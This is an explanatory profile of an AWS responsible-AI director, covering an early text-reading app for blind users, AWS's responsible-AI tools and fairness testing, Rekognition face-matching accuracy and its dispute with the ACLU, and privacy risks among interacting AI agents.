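Avila (2012), one of the first people to try the app, reported in *TextDetective* that it recognized only part of a page. The blogger majid (2012) compared it with Prizmo, a $9.99 OCR app for sighted users, on a complicated page with several columns and images. Text Detective recognized only one or two paragraphs, and it was slower and less accurate than Prizmo. Because it worked only with the phone held sideways and most documents are upright, it was difficult to take a sharp picture of the whole page.

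That was a single difficult page in good light, so it doesn't show how well the app read an envelope or a medicine label. Prizmo wasn't an easy substitute for a blind person either, because it relied on the user to crop the picture for better accuracy, which majid considered impossible without sight. Text Detective had fully accessible controls, but its users still had to get the page in front of the camera.

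### The sale to Amazon

Neither TEDAI nor The Org's career profile *Mark Nitzberg* gives a date for Amazon's purchase of Blindsight. The company profile of January 2014 lists Blindsight as privately held, though it may have been out of date. Blindsight applied for a follow-up patent, *System and Method for Detecting Text in Real-World Color Images* (2011). Google Patents lists that application as abandoned and the original patent as expired for a fee-related reason.

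Nitzberg was director of computer vision products at Amazon's subsidiary A9, according to his Simon & Schuster author page. No public source shows whether Hallinan joined Amazon through the sale.

His volunteer roles at Stanford and in Madagascar are just as hard to place, since TEDAI gives no dates for them either.

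## His responsible AI work at Amazon Web Services

Hallinan's author notes from 2023 describe him as leading initiatives in "the science and practice of Responsible AI" at AWS. He gave his title as Director of Responsible AI in December 2025 at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference, which is the latest dated evidence of it. He told the audience that his team of scientists and engineers works on open scientific problems and turns the solutions into best practices for AWS's own teams and its customers. The source for this talk, *re:Invent 2025*, is an automatic transcript that software translated into Japanese and then back into English, so it is more reliable for his arguments than for his exact words.

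Other people at Amazon have similar titles. Diya Wynn, the responsible AI lead at AWS, helps customers build fair systems, according to Tech Brew's *How AWS helps companies manage AI responsibly* (2023). She has also provided information to legislators, according to ASU+GSV Summit's *Diya Wynn*. Rahul Gupta leads responsible AI in a different part of the company, Amazon's Artificial General Intelligence organization, according to the University of Washington's *Building trust into AI*.

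### Three posts for AWS

Hallinan's first post, which he wrote alone, dates from 26 July 2023, according to AWS News' *AWS Reaffirms its Commitment to Responsible Generative AI* (2023). He named six concerns about AI that generates text, images or code: accuracy, fairness, intellectual property, appropriate use, toxicity and privacy. He wrote that Amazon would deal with them in the training data, in the models, and in the software that screens users' requests and the models' answers, but he set no targets or deadlines. For example, the programming assistant CodeWhisperer already showed the licence and source of open-source code when a suggestion called for it.

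He wrote the second, *Announcing new tools and capabilities to enable responsible AI innovation*, with Vasi Philomin, AWS's vice president for generative AI, during re:Invent in late November 2023. It was more specific:

- Guardrails, then in preview, let a customer list topics to avoid and set filters for harmful content. A bank could stop its chatbot from giving investment advice.
- Model Evaluation, also in preview, compared models on measures such as accuracy and toxicity, using automatic tests or human reviewers.
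- Every picture from the Titan Image Generator would carry an invisible watermark identifying it as AI-generated.
- If someone sued a customer for copyright infringement over the output of certain Amazon services, AWS would defend the case and pay any judgment or settlement.

A third post for AWS, which Hallinan wrote with the technologist Rachna Chadha, came out on 19 November 2025. It announced the Responsible AI Lens, a set of questions and best practices for teams that build AI applications.

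### Why fairness is harder to define for text

Hallinan has spoken at re:Invent at least twice with Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who works part-time for Amazon. According to AWS's short summary of their 2023 session, both men discussed why responsible AI is harder to define and enforce for generative models than for traditional ones, and recommended narrow use cases, attention to risk, and consultation with the people affected. In 2025, Kearns covered the scientific problems and Hallinan covered the practice.

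Fairness is easiest to measure for a yes-or-no prediction. Suppose a model checks 100 women and 100 men who all have a disease, and misses it in 10 of the women and 20 of the men. Developers can add data or retrain the model until the two error rates are close, as Kearns and Aaron Roth explain in Amazon Science's *Responsible AI in the wild*. Developers still have to choose which errors to equalise, since equal rates of missed disease don't guarantee equal rates of false alarms.

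Speech recognition is harder because a recording isn't labeled with the speaker's race or gender. Kearns and Roth describe how AWS gathers speech from people with many accents and compares the word error rate. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Some speakers also report their demographic details, so AWS can check for differences by race and gender.

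Errors in free text are hard to count because there is often no correct answer to compare it with. AWS's *Responsible AI Lens* (2025) uses the example of whether a program writes condominium advertisements that are equally welcoming to every group of buyers. A developer first has to decide what "welcoming" means. An advertisement that praises the short walk to church contains no insult and would pass a toxicity filter, but it could put off buyers of other faiths. The result also depends on which condominiums the developer tests and how often, since the program may describe the same one differently each time.

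This is one reason to define the use case narrowly. A team can list the phrases that cause trouble in property advertisements and ask different kinds of buyers to rate the results, but nobody could draw up such a list for everything a general chatbot might write.

### Hallinan on testing

In his part of the 2025 talk, Hallinan argued that much of the industry still treated AI as clever software. Ordinary software follows rules that a developer can write down in English, but a statistical model learns from data, so in practice its specification is a dataset.

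Customers therefore have to do some of the testing, whereas with ordinary software they can expect the developer to have made it work. AWS doesn't see the prompts that customers send to models on Bedrock, its service for using and building on foundation models (large models that suit many tasks), so it can only guess what they will be. Kearns and Roth give the example of a hospital ward where new equipment makes a noise that the speech recognition model hasn't processed before. The model's error rate could rise, and more for some accents than for others.

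Hallinan also warned that a new version of a model can be better on average but worse for some users. Suppose 900 of a service's 1,000 test images show people from one group and 100 show people from another. The old version gets 90 per cent right for both groups. If the new version gets 95 per cent right for the larger group and 80 per cent for the smaller, its overall score rises to 93.5 per cent, but the error rate for the smaller group doubles.

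His main point was that performance depends on the system and the test data together, which also applies to his employer's claims. AWS's *Advancing AI trust with new responsible AI tools, capabilities, and resources* (2024) says Guardrails blocks up to 85 per cent more harmful content than the models' own protections, but names no test data, so customers can't tell how much Guardrails would help with their own users.

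Hallinan argued that a released model has some level of fairness, privacy and safety, whether or not anyone planned it, and that others can measure it. In his view, responsible AI means deciding explicitly what those levels should be, though a team may postpone a decision if it discloses that it has done so.

### A search for missing children, step by step

Hallinan used face recognition to show what a "narrow" use case is. He argued that recognising missing children and finding actors in a video library are use cases, but a face recognition service is not. The Lens divides the work into eight areas, from describing the use case to monitoring the finished system. Hallinan didn't work through the missing-children example, so the details and numbers here are invented.

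In this use case, a charity photographs unidentified children and compares each picture with 20,000 photographs of missing children. A caseworker checks every suggested match before anyone contacts a family. The charity should consult the people affected: caseworkers, parents, the police, child-protection specialists and adults who went missing as children.

Hallinan advises teams to assess benefits and risks with as little reference as possible to the particular AI solution. For a service that uses face recognition to find missing children, the benefit is that children get home. The search may also miss a child or give a family false hope. An abusive parent could use the service to find a child who has run away, and better face recognition would make that risk worse.

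**Release criteria** are the results the system must achieve before anyone uses it. The charity runs 1,000 test searches, and in 100 of them the child's photograph is in the collection. The program gives each pair of faces a similarity score from 0 to 100 and suggests a match if the score exceeds a threshold.

| Threshold | Children found, out of 100 | False matches | Share of suggestions that are right |
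|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 96 | 240 | 29% |
| 90 | 92 | 60 | 61% |
| 95 | 85 | 15 | 85% |

A lower threshold finds more children but produces more false matches. At a threshold of 80, caseworkers would have 336 suggestions to check, or about one for every three searches. The checking is probably worth it, since they would find 11 more children than at 95. If the system contacted families automatically, 240 false matches would be unacceptable.

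Hallinan also told builders to consider statistical uncertainty. With 100 children in the test, a result of 96 per cent is compatible with a true rate between about 90 and 98 per cent. If the charity wants to be confident of finding 95 per cent, it needs a larger test.

The test pictures should resemble the real ones, including old photographs, poorly lit ones and pictures of siblings who look alike. The charity should also check the results separately by age, sex and skin tone. It has to design the system to limit who can see where a child is. After release, the charity needs to keep testing, because doubling the collection would roughly double the number of false matches at the same threshold.

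Hallinan acknowledged that choosing the measures is one of the hardest parts, because for many properties the scientific literature offers too many options. Teams using the Lens make that choice themselves. AWS presents its contents as considerations rather than requirements, and warns against using it as a legal compliance checklist. The Lens doesn't cover the design of general-purpose systems such as foundation models.

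### How an AI Service Card works

An AI Service Card is an AWS document that states what an AI service is for, where it is weak and how AWS tested it. AWS launched the series with three cards on 30 November 2022 (AWS, 2022) and had 16 by December 2024. One of the first three covers face matching in Rekognition, AWS's image analysis service. AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, a version of that card, describes the release current on 30 October 2024.

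Rekognition finds the face in each picture, crops the head and turns it upright. It converts each face into a "face vector", a list of numbers that represents it, and compares the vectors to produce a similarity score from 0 to 100. It can compare two faces or search a collection the customer has supplied. The customer decides what counts as a match by setting a minimum score, having a person judge, or both.

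The card describes two kinds of intended use. To verify someone's identity, a customer might compare a selfie with a passport photograph and require a score of 95, because an impostor may try to fool the system. To find relatives in holiday videos, a score of 80 may be enough, because the pictures vary more and few people have a reason to cheat. Rekognition does not support cartoon faces or pictures so blurred that a person couldn't recognise the face.

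Much of the card is about conditions that make pictures of the same person differ. It lists lighting first, then head pose, focus, resolution, objects covering the face, expression, and changes to the skin such as make-up or sunburn. AWS advises customers to keep these conditions similar in the pictures they compare, or to store several pictures of each person.

Hallinan had worked on the same problem at Harvard, where he modelled how lighting changes the image of a face. But the card lists no author, and no public source credits him with it or with any part of Rekognition.

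The card's results by demographic group come from a test by iBeta, an outside laboratory. iBeta divided its pictures into six groups by skin tone and gender and set the threshold at 95. In the group with the lowest rate of correct matches, Rekognition recognised 99.97185 per cent of the pairs that showed the same person, so it missed about one pair in 3,550. The lowest rate for telling different people apart was 99.99988 per cent, which means about 1.2 false matches per million pairs.

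No group's rate of correct matches can exceed 100 per cent, so the rates differ by less than 0.03 percentage points between groups. That is strong evidence of even performance, but only on pictures like these, which were all sharp, well lit and unobstructed. Even a false-match rate this low would produce about 1.2 false matches per search, on average, if it applied to a collection of a million strangers.

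### The dispute over Rekognition

The best-known criticism came from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, which in July 2018 used Rekognition to compare members of the US Congress with 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members, disproportionately people who weren't white, according to Inverse's *Amazon Responds to ACLU's Highly Critical Report of Its Rekognition Software*. Amazon replied that the ACLU hadn't used the software correctly for that kind of test. They disagreed mainly about the threshold, which the ACLU had left at the default of 80, while Amazon recommended at least 95 for police work.

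Both sides had a point. Congress has 535 members, so the test compared about 13.4 million pairs of faces. If each of the 28 members matched one photograph, the error rate was about two per million pairs, which sounds very low. But 5 per cent of the members were falsely matched, and any of them could have become a suspect if the police had trusted the result. A higher threshold would have removed some of the false matches, but it wouldn't by itself have ensured that the rest fell evenly across racial groups.

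Hallinan is right that customers must test on their own data, because only they know what their pictures look like. But a customer who keeps the default setting in effect lets the supplier choose the threshold. In a post on police use, AWS wrote that people, not software alone, should make the judgement in public safety cases. It also quoted its executive Matt Wood, who thought it reasonable for the government to specify the confidence levels that police must use.

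Amazon paused police use of Rekognition's face matching in June 2020 and extended the ban indefinitely in 2021, as Biometric Update's *Amazon rolling out AI service cards for transparency on facial recognition limitations* reports. The 2024 card still lists a moratorium on police use in criminal investigations. The iBeta results are newer and much better than the ACLU's, but they don't settle the argument about police use, where pictures are often poor and a search may cover a large collection.

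Kearns and Roth acknowledge that outside tests have brought AWS critical publicity. They would like to see more "bias bounties", in which a company invites outsiders to look for unfair results, much as software companies pay hackers to report security flaws.

### From models to agents

The Lens lists ten dimensions of responsible AI: controllability, privacy, security, safety, veracity, robustness, fairness, explainability, transparency and governance. In 2023 and 2024 AWS had used eight, combining privacy with security and veracity with robustness. Intellectual property, one of the six concerns in Hallinan's first post, is not a separate dimension.

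In December 2024, AWS announced that four of its services, not including Rekognition, had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers how the company manages risk and doesn't measure how accurate or fair a model is. AWS's *Responsible AI* blog also has guidance on ISO/IEC 42005:2025, a standard for assessing an AI system's impact.

By the 2025 talk, Hallinan was most concerned with agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. He expected them to work for longer, to start tasks without being asked, and to deal more with other companies' systems. Any of these changes could cause trouble for people who never chose to use an agent. In one of his examples, a small beach restaurant with an old-fashioned telephone can't keep up with all the calls from AI travel agents. Cancellations also hurt the restaurant because it has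 few tables.

He also described a privacy risk that a builder could miss by checking each exchange separately. An agent gives a credit card number to a second agent and a social security number to a third, and both exchanges are appropriate. But if the other two agents have the same owner and share a memory, that owner now has both numbers. Hallinan advised builders to trace every flow of data at the start, including what goes into logs, and to test agents in simulated environments, because a fixed set of questions often can't show how the agents will interact.

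Security engineers often favour "zero trust", which means verifying everything. Hallinan thought that agents relying entirely on this approach would never have productive exchanges. He argued that people make workable decisions about trust all the time with help from norms, standards and laws, and that agents will need something similar. They will also need shared services that can handle the traffic. Amazon has a tool that checks whether a picture carries the watermark of its Nova models, but it was built for people, and Hallinan expected it to fail if billions of agents began using it.
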